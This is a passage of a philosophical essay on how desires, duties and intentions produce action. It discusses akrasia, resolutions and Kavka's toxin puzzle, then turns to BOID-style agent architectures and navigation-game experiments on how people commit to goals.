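The feelings Sinhababu describes are weaker evidence than he suggests. People freed from an obligation often feel relieved, but this may be only because the task was unpleasant. If the waiter told Ben that the beer was free, Ben might be relieved just to keep his money. The teacher's anxiety about facing his students is better evidence, because it concerns breaking the promise. But recognizing the duty could have produced that anxiety, just as Searle thinks it can produce a desire. Sinhababu makes a good case that aversion can explain how acting from duty feels, but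 he doesn't show that the teacher felt the aversion before he recognized the duty.

The argument from simplicity also depends partly on how people acquire the aversion. Children may come to dread breaking promises only because adults scold them for it and they already dislike being scolded. But if a child can come to dread it just by understanding why promises matter, reasoning can produce a desire.

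### What each side predicts

When Humeans use "want" in the broad sense, the dispute is only about words, because both sides expect the same things to happen and disagree only about whether to call Ben's state a desire. Sinhababu disagrees with Searle and Nagel about more than words.

Suppose Ben has never cared about paying his debts, and owing money has never made him anxious. One evening a friend explains why customers owe a bar for what they drink, and Ben sincerely agrees. On Sinhababu's theory, his agreement won't move him to pay unless it connects with something he already desires, such as his friend's good opinion. On Searle's and Nagel's views, it could move him by itself.

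This difference is hard to test because Sinhababu can explain Ben's paying by supposing that he had an aversion all along, and Searle can explain his not paying by supposing that he never recognized the reason. To avoid making their theories true by definition, Sinhababu would need to detect the earlier aversion through its other effects, such as anxiety, and Searle would need a way to tell that someone has recognized a reason without waiting to see what he does. Studies of health behaviour measure people's sense of moral obligation separately from their other attitudes, but that sense of obligation might be an aversion, so both sides can accept the results.

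Tuomela raises a related worry about Searle's use of "recognition". In one passage, Searle says that recognizing a reason as valid guarantees that a person acts on it. He also says that someone else's pain and need for help give us a reason to help. If both are true, either almost everyone is an altruist or Searle means something much stronger by "recognize" than most people do.

The disagreement also has consequences for ethics. Michael Smith described a conflict among three ideas: that moral judgements are beliefs, that they motivate by themselves, and that no belief motivates by itself. If Sinhababu is right about human beings, either their moral judgements aren't beliefs or someone can sincerely judge that he ought to pay a bill and have no motivation to pay it.

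The equal-standing claim would also be false of human beings, because a duty would always need help from an aversion the person already had. Sinhababu has shown how this could be true, but nobody has clearly established that it is. Ben's case does support the more modest claim that a duty can lead someone to form an intention to do something that doesn't appeal to him at all, and Sinhababu can accept that claim.

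### Acknowledging a duty without intending to fulfil it

Ben can also admit that he owes the money and still not intend to pay. Suppose the waiter goes into the kitchen and Ben walks out, even though he thinks it would be best, all things considered, to stay and pay. This is akrasia, because he acts intentionally against his own judgement of what is best.

On Davidson's account of akrasia, Ben's conclusion in favour of paying is only conditional, and his all-out judgement favours leaving. He doesn't contradict himself, but he violates what Davidson called the *principle of continence*, which is to do what one judges best given all the available relevant reasons.

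Davidson also noticed that a sense of duty can lead someone to act against their better judgment. In a 1970 essay, he describes a man who has just settled down in bed when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. The man concludes that, all things considered, it would be better to stay in bed, because missing one night will hardly matter and getting up may spoil his sleep. But his feeling that he ought to brush his teeth is too strong, and he gets up. He is akratic too, even though he acts from duty.

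Searle thinks akrasia can occur even when nothing is wrong with a person's beliefs, desires or judgements. According to Metapsychology's *Rationality in Action*, another review of his book, he denies that rational actions have sufficient causes. He describes three gaps: between a person's reasons and his decision, between the decision and the start of the action, and between starting the action and finishing it. Ben might see that he owes the money without deciding to pay, or decide to pay and then not reach for his wallet. Tuomela connects weakness of will mainly with the gap after the decision.

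Konch and Panda (2025), in *Aristotle and Searle on Desirable Action*, report that Searle regards actions based on desire as vulnerable to akrasia. But on Searle's own theory, gaps follow any reason, including one a person has created for himself, so Ben's duty doesn't protect him from akrasia either. If there is a gap between Ben's reasons and his decision, it is also hard to see how recognizing a reason could guarantee that he acts on it.

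The gaps leave room for Ben to fail, but they don't explain why he walks out tonight when he paid last week. One possible explanation, on Sinhababu's theory, is that Ben can see the open door, which strengthens his desire to leave, but can't see the waiter, whose face might have strengthened his aversion to cheating. Tuomela also argues that when someone acts as he intended, his intention and other attitudes together were a sufficient cause on that occasion, even though the same attitudes might not be enough on another.

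Brandom's explanation depends on the difference between "should" and "shall". When Ben says "I should pay", he attributes a commitment to himself, as the waiter might attribute it to him. When he says "I shall pay", he takes on the commitment, which is what it means to intend to pay. People usually take on the commitments they attribute to themselves, but in akrasia they don't. Brandom thinks this is no more mysterious than holding conflicting beliefs. This explains how someone can accept a duty without forming the intention to fulfil it, but not what stopped Ben from taking on the commitment.

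On Davidson's and Brandom's accounts, Ben never forms an effective intention to pay. Searle also allows for someone who decides to pay and then doesn't. People seem to fail in both ways, and we can describe the difference only if accepting a duty and intending to fulfil it are distinct.

### Giving up a resolution

Suppose Ben feels guilty on Friday night and resolves to go back on Saturday and pay. On Saturday he reflects that the bar is always full and that the beer was flat. He comes to think it would be better to stay at home, and he does. He isn't akratic this time, because he does what he now judges best. But he has given up his resolution too easily, which Richard Holton thinks is what people usually mean by weakness of will. When Ben walked out of the bar, he was akratic but had no resolution to give up.

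Holton thinks temptation often works by changing a person's judgement, as it does on Saturday, and he calls this *judgement shift*. In *Resolution and Resolve*, Bruxvoort (2023) retells an example of Bratman's in which what someone wants changes in a similar way. Ann likes to read after dinner, but she can't concentrate if she has more than one beer. Before dinner she prefers one beer and a good book to several beers and no book. Once she has drunk the first beer, she briefly prefers a second beer to the book. If she acted only on her present preferences, she would never get to her book.

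On Holton's theory, a resolution consists of two intentions, one to do something and another not to let that intention be deflected. Alida Liberman objects that whatever tempts a person to abandon the first intention should also tempt him to abandon the second. If Ben thinks he has good reason to stay at home, he will think he has equally good reason to reconsider his resolution. Liberman suggests that a resolution is instead an intention and a desire not to reconsider it. That desire might survive temptation because it comes from a different concern, such as wanting to be someone who carries out his plans.

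Bruxvoort replies that temptation can overwhelm this desire too, and concludes that the most rational way to resist temptation is to become someone who isn't tempted. That may be good long-term advice, but it won't get Ben to the bar on Saturday. The objection to Liberman also seems too strong if it means that an extra desire can't help, because a desire that temptation can sometimes overwhelm may be enough at other times.

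### A million dollars for an intention

People can also want very much to have an intention and be unable to form it. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines an offer from an eccentric billionaire. Suppose that he makes it to a woman called Maya. He shows her a toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm, and explains the terms:

- At midnight tonight, a reliable brain scanner will check whether she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon.
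- By 10 a.m. tomorrow, she will have a million dollars in her bank account if she had the intention at midnight.
- Tomorrow afternoon, she may drink the toxin or not, and she keeps the money either way.

Maya would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. But she knows that by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and that drinking the toxin can't change which. She will then have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to. If she plans to form the intention and drop it after midnight, she doesn't intend to drink the toxin, and at most intends to form that intention. Gritting her teeth and repeating that she will drink it doesn't give her the intention either.

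Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting, and not commands that people can give themselves whenever they like. He thinks those reasons limit what people can intend, much as evidence limits what they can believe.

The billionaire's contract rules out some ways Maya could otherwise get herself to intend to drink the toxin. She could promise someone who would never release her that she will drink it, or she could sign an agreement to give everything she owns to the political party she likes least if she doesn't. The promise would create a duty to drink the toxin, and the agreement would give her a consequence she wants to avoid by drinking it. Either would help because it would count in favour of *drinking*.

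A duty only to have the intention would help Maya form it as little as her desire for the money does. If she had promised her sister to do everything she could to win the million dollars, she would have a duty to try to form the intention to drink the toxin, but still no reason to drink it once the scan was over. Wants and duties therefore normally lead to intentions in the same way, by giving people reasons for the act itself. This similarity doesn't settle whether a duty can lead to an intention without the help of an aversion.

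The puzzle doesn't count against the belief-desire model either. Maya expects that drinking the toxin won't raise her chance of having the million dollars. So on Sinhababu's account, her desire for the money, however strong, doesn't motivate her to drink, which is why it doesn't turn into an intention to drink.

Philosophers disagree about whether Maya can't intend to drink the toxin at all or can intend it only irrationally. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, observes that most discussions concern rational intentions, and argues that the puzzle raises difficult questions about intending itself. A lack of good reasons can't be the whole obstacle, because akratic people intend to do things they think they have better reason not to do. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, suggests that Maya can't form the intention because she can't see what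 would explain her drinking it. A smoker who thinks he should quit can at least explain his next cigarette by how much he will enjoy it.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, thinks instead that a rational person could form the intention and should then drink the toxin. In his version, the donor pays at midnight and she is to drink at eight the next morning. Gauthier judges ways of deliberating by how well people's lives go if they use them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the million dollars is worth 100 to Maya and a day's illness is worth -5. If she always does whatever will be best from that moment on, she won't drink the toxin. She knows this beforehand, so she can't form the intention and ends up with 0. If she is someone who carries out such intentions, she ends up with 95. Taking the money without drinking would be worth 100, but she can't intend to drink while planning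 not to.

Gauthier thinks it is rational to break a commitment if keeping it would leave someone worse off than if he had never made it. For example, he might have promised to meet a friend tomorrow, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. This condition doesn't apply to Maya's intention, because being ill with a million dollars is better for her than never having formed it.

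He also asks us to imagine that she could convince the donor by spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth that will release the toxin at eight. This would be worth doing for a million dollars. Gauthier argues that it must then be rational for her to just decide to drink the toxin, since she would get the same money without the uncomfortable night.

*On the Rationalist*, a paper about answers of this kind, objects that Gauthier has not ruled out "rational irrationality". It may be rational for Maya to make herself into someone who will drink the toxin, even though drinking it will be irrational. Similarly, a false belief can be useful, but that doesn't make it true. Gauthier rejects the comparison because beliefs aim at truth and he thinks particular actions have no comparable standard. His opponents think the standard for an action is whether it will do the person any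 good from then on. Drinking the toxin fails that standard once the money is in the bank, because it would only make Maya ill for a day.

Even on Gauthier's view, Maya can intend to drink the toxin only if she thinks drinking it will be rational when the time comes. Kavka thinks her desire for the money can't make drinking it rational, because by then she will either have won the money or not. Gauthier thinks it can, because her reason for forming the intention also gives her a reason to carry it out.

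## A software agent that ranks obligations, intentions and desires

We can't observe directly whether an old aversion to cheating made Ben pay, but a program is easier to inspect. Anyone who writes software that acts on duties has to decide how a duty leads to an action, and other people can read that decision in the code. The designs that computer scientists have tried show which arrangements of wants, duties and intentions can work, although people's minds may work differently.

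### Software with beliefs, desires and intentions

Most of these designs build on belief-desire-intention software, which Bratman's planning theory inspired. Such a program keeps separate records of what it treats as true, what it should try to bring about and what it has committed to doing. Rao and Georgeff (1995) recommended the approach for jobs such as managing air traffic and telecommunications networks. "Belief", "desire" and "intention" are names for these records, and using them doesn't imply that the program has feelings.

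The program keeps a record of its intentions so that it doesn't drop one job whenever another turns up. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary household robot called Bobby that finishes nothing because it always obeys the latest order. Bobby's owner sends it out for beer, but on the way the owner's partner tells it to go home and clean. As it is about to start mopping, a friend asks it to clear the snow off a car.

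Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, tried to define the commitment that Bobby lacks. Their main idea is a *persistent goal*. An agent has a persistent goal to bring something about if:

- it believes that the thing isn't true yet
- it has the goal that the thing will be true later
- it won't drop this goal until it believes either that the thing is true or that it never will be.

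An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal to have done the action and to have believed, just beforehand, that it was about to do it. If Bobby intended to fetch the beer, it would keep trying until it believed that it had succeeded or never could. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) also let an agent drop a goal when its reason for the goal disappears, as might happen if Bobby's owner gave up drinking.

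Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, report Munindar Singh's objection that under this definition an agent could never intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. A lumberjack who has just swung his axe believes that he has just swung it, so he can't have a persistent goal to have done so. Creel and his co-authors reply that each action should come with an expected result. The second swing then counts as intentional because it is meant to deepen the cut.

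Cohen and Levesque build intentions out of goals and beliefs, which goes against the irreducibility claim. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intentions as basic states alongside beliefs and goals. They can then describe agents that differ in how long they keep an intention:

- A *blindly committed* agent keeps it until it believes it has succeeded.
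- A *single-minded* agent also drops it on ceasing to believe that success is possible.
- An *open-minded* agent keeps it until it believes it has succeeded or no longer has the goal.

If the only shop had closed for good, a blindly committed Bobby would keep trying to buy beer there, while a single-minded Bobby would give up.

Neither of these theories treats duties as a separate category. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent can intend only its goals, which are a consistent selection from its desires. A programmer who wanted Bobby to keep promises would have to enter each promise as a desire. Similarly, in Velleman's standard story, every intention starts from a desire.

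Some programmers also saw no need to write duties into software, since a program should never break its rules. But an agent that makes its own decisions may have to break some of them, either because it has a stronger desire to do something else or because two of its duties conflict. Its designer then has to specify what happens in each case.

### How BOID works

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) gave obligations their own component. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and each component is a set of if-then rules, such as the obligation "if I go to the conference, I should not stay in a luxury hotel". Some rules have no condition, such as a desire to stay in a luxury hotel. Like Brandom's inferences about umbrellas and neckties, the rules hold only when nothing interferes.

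The program builds up a list of statements, which the designers call an *extension*. The list begins with whatever the agent has observed, and the program then repeats these steps:

1. Find every rule that applies. A rule applies if its "if" part is on the list, its "then" part is not yet on the list, and nothing on the list contradicts the "then" part.
2. Take the rule with the highest priority among those that apply, and add its "then" part to the list, along with anything that follows logically.
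3. Go back to step 1, and stop when no rule applies.

The condition that the "then" part is not yet on the list comes from *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002). The 2001 definition omits it and, read literally, would let the top rule apply forever and block all the others.

Each addition to the list can make new rules apply. For example, a duty to go and help the neighbours may create a duty to tell them you are coming. When the list is finished, a planning component uses it to work out what to do.

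The four components can come in 24 orders of priority. Broersen and his co-authors consider only the six that put beliefs first, because the other orders allow wishful thinking. Suppose an agent wants a long holiday but believes it can't get time off work. If desires came before beliefs, "holiday" would go on the list before any belief could rule it out, and the agent would start planning a trip it can't take.

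The designers name kinds of agent according to these rankings. A *stable* agent ranks its intentions above both its obligations and its desires. (Dastani and van der Torre require only that intentions outrank desires.) A *selfish* agent ranks desires above obligations, and a *social* agent does the reverse, so a stable agent can be either selfish or social.

### The cinema and the conference

In one of the designers' examples, a man intends to go to the cinema but has a duty to visit his mother. Suppose he believes that he can't do both. The rules are:

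- Intention: go to the cinema.
- Obligation: visit your mother.
- Beliefs: if you go to the cinema, you won't visit her; if you visit her, you won't go to the cinema.

If intentions rank above obligations, the man goes to the cinema. The list starts empty, so neither belief rule applies yet. The intention and the obligation both apply, but the intention has priority, so "cinema" goes on the list. The first belief rule now applies and adds "no visit". This contradicts the obligation, so the obligation no longer applies.

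If obligations rank above intentions, "visit" goes on the list first. The second belief rule then adds "no cinema", so the intention no longer applies and he visits his mother. He has no desire to visit her in either version.

In the second example, a woman intends to go to a conference. She desires to stay in a luxury hotel but has a duty not to if she goes. If she is a stable agent, she first adds "conference" to her list, because intentions come first. The duty and the desire then both apply. If she is also social, she adds "no luxury hotel" next, and her desire no longer applies. If she is selfish instead, she adds "luxury hotel", and her duty no longer applies.

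All six orders give these results:

| Order of priority | Kind of agent | Cinema or mother | Hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOD | stable and social | cinema | not luxury |
| BIDO | stable and selfish | cinema | luxury |
| BOID | social | mother | not luxury |
| BODI | social | mother | luxury |
| BDIO | selfish | cinema | luxury |
| BDOI | selfish | mother | luxury |

The BODI agent books the luxury hotel even though it ranks every duty above every desire. Its duty applies only if it is going to the conference, and "conference" isn't on its list at the start. Because the agent ranks the desire above the intention, it adds "luxury hotel" before "conference". By the time the duty applies, "luxury hotel" is already on the list and contradicts what the duty requires.

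In *How to make the BOID ethical (and other observations)*, Broersen (2020) describes a similar problem for a BIOD agent with four rules. The agent intends to go to a party. If it goes, it wants to drive, and it has a duty to drink with its friends. If it drives, it intends not to drink. "Party" goes on the list first. The intention not to drink doesn't apply yet, because "drive" isn't on the list. The duty then adds "drink", and the desire adds "drive". The intention not to drink now applies, but "drink" is already on the list, so the agent drinks and drives.

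A sensible person would work backwards from the drinking and decide not to drive. BOID always takes the highest-ranked rule that applies at the moment and never uses a rule in reverse. Broersen isn't certain that the result is wrong, but it is hard to defend.

### Comparing whole outcomes

So far the order of priority has settled every conflict, but some agents have no fixed preference between two components. Dastani and van der Torre describe a man who owes money, intends to go to a conference and wants a holiday, but can afford only one of the three. He pays his debt the first time and chooses the conference when he is in the same position again. He seems to rank his duties and intentions equally, and both above his desires.

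Two duties can also conflict. Broersen and his co-authors borrow an example in which Al has a duty to do a task for Bob and a duty to do one for Chris, but can't do both. If he isn't going to do Bob's task, he also has a duty to tell Bob. Bob's task may be trivial, but if Al says nothing, people will think he's unreliable.

Many methods for resolving conflicts look for the smallest set of things that clash. Here that set contains only the two tasks, since Al can do Chris's task and still tell Bob. But Al can't choose sensibly by comparing only the tasks, because dropping Bob's creates a duty to tell him. If Al can't reach Bob today, he would fail in that duty too, which makes dropping Bob's task a worse choice.

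A fuller version of BOID handles this by giving the two duties the same priority. When two rules tie, the program makes two copies of the list, adds the "then" part of a different rule to each, and finishes both. In one outcome, Al does Bob's task, and in the other he does Chris's task, doesn't do Bob's, and tells Bob. Another component picks one outcome and sends it to the planner. If the planner can't find a way to carry it out, the component sends the next best outcome.

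The designers say less about how the agent should choose between outcomes. Their suggestions include picking one at random, picking the one that satisfies more desires, or picking the one that has most in common with the others. They admit that every method has drawbacks but point out that the agent has to choose something.

### What BOID shows about wants and duties

The outcome BOID picks becomes its set of prior intentions for the next round. If Leila's desires for the coastal and inland trains have the same priority and she believes she can take only one, BOID produces an outcome for each and may pick the coastal one at random. In the next round, "take the coastal train" is an intention. If her intentions outrank her desires, BOID puts it on the list first, which rules out the inland train even though her two desires are still equal. An intention is therefore both the result of one decision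 and an input to later ones, as Bratman thought.

Duties can also produce intentions directly. The man who ranks obligations above intentions would visit his mother even if his program contained no desires, and the visit would be among his intentions in the next round. So the equal-standing claim that a duty can form an intention without a separate want is coherent.

This doesn't show that human beings work the same way. A Humean might also say that BOID's obligations are really desires. The designers call obligations external and desires internal, but the two kinds of rule have the same form and pass the same test. If an agent had only one motivating rule, moving it from the obligations to the desires would not change what the agent did.

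For Brandom, the difference would depend on whether a rule belongs in the program of everyone at the bank or only in Daniel's. BOID leaves this out because it models one agent at a time. It also can't describe Daniel's position while his letter of appointment is still in the post, because a duty exists in BOID only if the agent has a rule for it. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) has separate formulas for an obligation and for an agent's belief that the obligation exists, but it has no symbols for desires or intentions.

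BOID also fits the nearest-cause claim, since wants and duties reach the planner only as part of the outcome the program has picked. But that outcome is a list of statements that contains more than what the agent intends. Suppose Ruth intends to go to the dentist and believes that it will hurt. Her list contains both "dentist" and "pain". If everything on it became an intention, she would intend to be in pain. Rao and Georgeff had designed their logic so that someone can intend to have a tooth filled and believe that pain is inevitable without intending the pain. Broersen suggests marking each statement on the list with its direction of fit, which would separate what Ruth expects from what she is trying to bring about.

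### Strengths, and where the ranking comes from

A fixed ranking can't represent how strong a want is or how serious a duty is. In a stable and social agent, one trivial duty outranks every desire it conflicts with, however strong or numerous those desires are. Dastani and van der Torre propose dividing the components so that serious duties rank above most desires and minor duties rank below them. This helps, but several small considerations still can't add up to outweigh a large one, as they can in decision theory or in Sinhababu's sums. The designers mention attaching gains and losses to the rules but leave this for later work.

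BOID doesn't explain why one rule should outrank another, either. Broersen says the "real moral source is the programmer" who supplied the rules about duties. He doubts that a rule like "help your neighbour" is general enough, because a programmer would need a separate rule for every such situation. He also worries that learning the rules from examples would lead to moral relativism. He suggests adding a component that contains general principles such as fairness and tolerance.

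In *BOID*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) present a revised system, called BOID*, meant to show some of the reasoning behind the ranking. In their main example, an agent has promised to meet a friend for lunch and sees a drowning child on the way. The original BOID would have one rule for keeping the appointment and one for helping the child, and a programmer would give the rule for helping a higher priority. The agent would help the child, but nothing in the program would explain why helping matters more.

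BOID* adds rules that lead from a purpose back to what would serve it, such as "in order to save a life, you ought to help the child" and "in order not to break a promise, you ought to meet your friend". The agent then goes through three stages:

1. It works out what to do from its beliefs and existing intentions alone. It has already decided on lunch, so the answer is to meet the friend.
2. It reasons back from its purposes. One chain leads from saving a life to helping the child, and the other from keeping promises to meeting the friend. Saving a life has the higher priority, so the first chain wins.
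3. It revises its intentions. It adds an intention to help if a child is drowning, and reduces the priority of the lunch intention to zero.

If the lunch had been impossible, the agent would have deleted that intention. BOID* also fits the nearest-cause claim more closely than the original. Wants and duties no longer add directly to the list that guides action. Instead, they change the agent's intentions, and the program then recalculates the list from the agent's beliefs and intentions.

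BOID* explains why helping the child comes before lunch, but someone still has to enter the higher priority for saving lives, and BOID* doesn't explain where that ranking comes from. Pandžić and his co-authors plan to replace fixed priorities with further rules. These rules might make obligations more important than desires in some situations but not in others, and they would need a justification too.

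### Obligations in recent models

Research on norms in systems of several agents goes back more than 25 years, according to *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026). *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) surveys several designs that add norms to beliefs, desires and intentions, including some in which an agent can decide to break a norm. In other designs, norms only limit what an agent may do. For example, *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) describes SocialBot, a program that learns its users' privacy rules and checks its plans against them before it shares information. These rules can stop SocialBot from sharing something, unlike a duty such as visiting one's mother, which gives an agent something new to do.

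More general models usually have no separate category for obligations. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), a survey, describes intentions as desires that an agent has adopted for active pursuit. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) applies the old terms to agents built on generative models, where intentions are active plans and calls to software tools, and desires are "goals and constraints". A duty would presumably count as a constraint and so as a kind of desire, which makes sense only if "desire" is used in its broad sense.

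Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, offer a formal vocabulary that different programs can share. Its mental states are beliefs, desires and intentions. They wrote eighteen questions that the vocabulary should be able to answer, including which desire a particular intention fulfils, but none mentions obligations. A duty could still appear as a "justification", their term for the evidence or rationale behind a mental state. The man who visits his mother only because he ought to would then have a justification for his intention, but no desire for it to fulfil unless someone added one.

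## A navigation game that tests whether people commit to a goal

BOID can break a tie between two desires at random and then keep to the result. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, tested whether people do something similar. In their computer game, players choose between two equally good goals, much as Leila did with her two trains. The researchers compared the players with a program that has desires but no intentions.

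The player uses the arrow keys to move a hungry character around a 15-by-15 grid. The grid has two restaurants, equally far from the start, and the player may go to either. Players are told to take as few steps as possible and can earn a small bonus for efficiency. The instructions don't mention intentions or sticking to a choice. Players also know that the character sometimes drifts into a neighbouring square they didn't choose. The chance of this is 10% at each step.

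### How the comparison program chooses

The program gets 30 points for reaching either restaurant and loses a thirtieth of a point for each move. It also values points less the later they come, multiplying them by 0.9 for every further move. It works out the value V of each square *s* from the values of the squares *s′* where its next move might land:

V(*s*) = the highest value, over possible moves *a*, of R(*s*, *a*) + 0.9 × Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × V(*s′*)

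R is the points for making the move, and P is the probability of landing in each square. The program starts with rough values and recalculates them until they stop changing. If we ignore drifts and the small penalty for moving, a restaurant five steps away is worth 30 × 0.9⁴, or about 19.7 points, and one seven steps away is worth 30 × 0.9⁶, or about 15.9. The program therefore nearly always heads for the nearer one. It makes occasional mistakes, as people do, and if two moves are equally good, it is equally likely to make either.

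This is the decision theorists' formula applied to a series of moves. The program keeps no record of where the character was heading, so it assigns a square the same value no matter how the character got there.

Suppose the character is six steps from each restaurant and the player tries to move towards the left-hand one. The experimenters secretly make the character drift right instead. The left-hand restaurant is now seven steps away and the right-hand one five. The program will go right, because it uses only the present distances. A player who has settled on the left-hand restaurant may go back towards it, even though it is two steps farther away than the other.

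### Going back to the first choice

Fifty students at Zhejiang University in China played ten rounds each. The drifts in the first nine rounds were random. In the tenth, the experimenters triggered a drift as soon as the player moved towards one restaurant and away from the other. No player reported noticing anything unusual. Thirty-five of the 50 players (70%) went back to the restaurant they had first headed for, although it was now farther away. The program never did this in its 50 runs.

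Leila's two trains stay equally good after she picks one, so the closest match to her case is a drift that leaves the restaurants equally near. This happened to players by chance 41 times in the first nine rounds, and they kept to their first choice 30 times (73%). The program kept to its first choice in 26 of its 52 such drifts (50%). In a second experiment, with 20 students and walls on the grid, the experimenters caused such a drift on purpose. 19 of the 20 players kept to their first choice, compared with 11 of the program's 20 runs.

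Players in the first experiment were also more likely to stick with a restaurant if they had taken more steps before showing which one they wanted. Cheng and colleagues think this is because longer deliberation leads to stronger commitment.

### Choosing a path that leads to only one restaurant

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without going to them. The second experiment tested whether players would also limit their own choices. Walls on the grid formed a crossroads. One path led to only one restaurant, while the other let the player put off choosing between the two. Both were equally short, so the program had no preference. The players' preference depended on how many steps they had taken before they reached the crossroads:

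| Steps before the crossroads | Players choosing the one-restaurant path |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 6 | 80% |

The first two figures are not reliably different from 50%, so the experimenters repeated the test online with 31 people. When the crossroads came after four steps, 64% chose the one-restaurant path, but only 34% did when it came at the start. People who hadn't had time to decide seem to have preferred to keep both restaurants available.

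Another 30 people played on maps with the same walls, but with the restaurants moved slightly so that both paths led to both restaurants. Their choices were close to even, at 48% and 45%, so the layout of the walls can't explain the first group's preferences.

### Settling the next goal early

The third experiment was more like Pac-Man. Twenty students moved around a grid that always had two dots on it. When a player ate one dot, the other stayed and a new one appeared elsewhere. A player who plans ahead may have settled on the remaining dot before the new one appears.

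When the two dots were equally near, players chose the old one about 57% of the time, while the program had no preference. Players also set off sooner towards old dots, after 353 milliseconds on average, compared with 405 for new ones. Distance still mattered much more than age. When one dot was five steps farther away than the other, players chose the farther dot in only 17% of rounds if it was the old one and 4% if it was the new one.

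This is weaker evidence of commitment than the other two experiments provide. Players had already seen the old dot and still had to find the new one, which could explain both the quicker start and the slight preference.

### Whether other desires explain the results

The comparison program acts only on a desire to eat and a desire to save steps, which it weighs again from each new position. The experiments show that players don't act this way. But a defender of the belief-desire model can say that players have more desires than the program does.

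People may dislike the effort of changing goals. In the example above, the nearer restaurant is worth almost 4 points more than the other, so a 4-point penalty for switching would make the program return to its first choice. Cheng and colleagues accept that such a penalty could explain why players go back. But it doesn't explain what they do at the crossroads, because both paths lead to the restaurant they have chosen and neither requires a switch.

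A program with a switching cost would also need a record of which restaurant it had been heading for. That record would serve part of the function that Bratman gives to intentions. A Humean could reply that the record is only a belief about what one has been doing, combined with a desire not to change.

A liking for finishing what they started could also explain why players go back, but not why they prefer the one-restaurant path, since either path lets them finish. It also fits the third experiment poorly, because players may not have started moving towards the remaining dot.

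Chu and Schulz (2022) studied a simpler choice in *Because I want to*. They showed adults and children aged four to six cartoons of two good deeds, such as helping a hungry kitten or a lost one, and asked them to choose one. Both groups tended to keep to their first choice even after it became the more demanding one. Chu and Schulz suggest that having a goal is rewarding in itself, because people then know immediately what to do. This could explain why players stick to a restaurant and perhaps why they favour the old dot. The navigation game can't rule this out, because someone who has come to value a goal for its own sake may move the same way as someone who has formed an intention.

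Players may also stick to their first choice because they have no time to make a new plan. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Intentional Commitment as Goal Perseverance in Human Planning* by pausing the game for two or five seconds after every drift. With either pause, only 30% of players went back to a restaurant that was now farther away, compared with 70% without a pause. Each pause group had only about 20 people, so the figures are rough, but the drop is large. Lack of time seems to explain much of the players' persistence, but not all, since the program never went back.

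The pause gave players time to think, but it may also have let their inclination towards the first restaurant fade, because the screen showed only a request to wait and they couldn't study the grid. This would fit Sinhababu's view that vivid sights strengthen desires. On his theory, heading for a restaurant might briefly make it more attractive. The result isn't a serious problem for Bratman either, because he thinks people may reconsider when something new comes up, and the drift had made the other restaurant the better choice. A closer test of Leila's case would be to pause the game while the restaurants were still equally near. If players' choices lasted through the pause, a passing inclination would be a less likely explanation.

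Limited computation explains the choices at the crossroads less well. Picking at random is the easiest way to choose between two equally short paths, and players must do extra work to notice that one of them leads to only one restaurant. Players also preferred that path more strongly when they had more steps in which to think. But taking it may save effort later, because the player can stop thinking about the other restaurant. Cheng and colleagues expect limits on computation to be part of the final explanation.

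So neither a switching cost nor a liking for finishing can explain all the results by itself, and limited computation explains some of them. A desire to avoid temptation might explain the choices at the crossroads, but only if the player already treats one restaurant as the goal and the other as a distraction. The experiments therefore support the modest version of the irreducibility claim, that an intention is more than the desires and beliefs that made the options equal. They leave open whether the extra state is another desire or belief.

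### Whether players act for an imagined observer

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind*, suggest that people commit to a goal partly so that an observer could tell what they are doing, and that they imagine such an observer even when they are alone. To test the idea, they wrote a program that works roughly as follows:

1. It starts out pursuing both restaurants, like the original program.
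2. After each move, it estimates how likely an onlooker would think it that each restaurant is the goal.
3. Once the two probabilities differ by more than 8 percentage points, it picks a restaurant at random, with those probabilities.
4. It then ignores the reward for the other restaurant and gets extra points for moves that make its choice clearer.

Like the players, this program came to prefer the one-restaurant path when it had taken more steps before the crossroads. This similarity isn't strong evidence, because the researchers had adjusted two of the program's settings to match the players' choices at the crossroads. With the same settings, the program also kept to its first choice after a setback in 90% of runs, close to the players' 95%.

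The researchers then asked 60 people to watch recorded paths and guess the destination of each. After eight steps, they gave the true destination an average probability of 73% when a person had made the path and 66% when the original program had. People's paths were somewhat easier to read, but this doesn't show that they were trying to be readable, since someone who settles on one restaurant and forgets the other will also tend to reveal their destination early.

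Having another person actually present has a clearer effect. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, repeated the setback that makes the first restaurant the farther one, with 50 people in each of four situations. When players were alone, 56% went back to their first choice, compared with 86% when someone sat in the room reading a book, 88% when they played beside a program they took for another person, and 92% when they played beside a real person.

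The size of the effect depends on the comparison group. The earlier study with the pauses also reported that 86% of players went back when someone else was in the room, but compared this with 70% of players who were alone, and that difference was only borderline. Across the two groups who played alone, 63% went back, still well below 86%. Having someone else in the room therefore probably strengthens commitment, but people also commit when they are alone.

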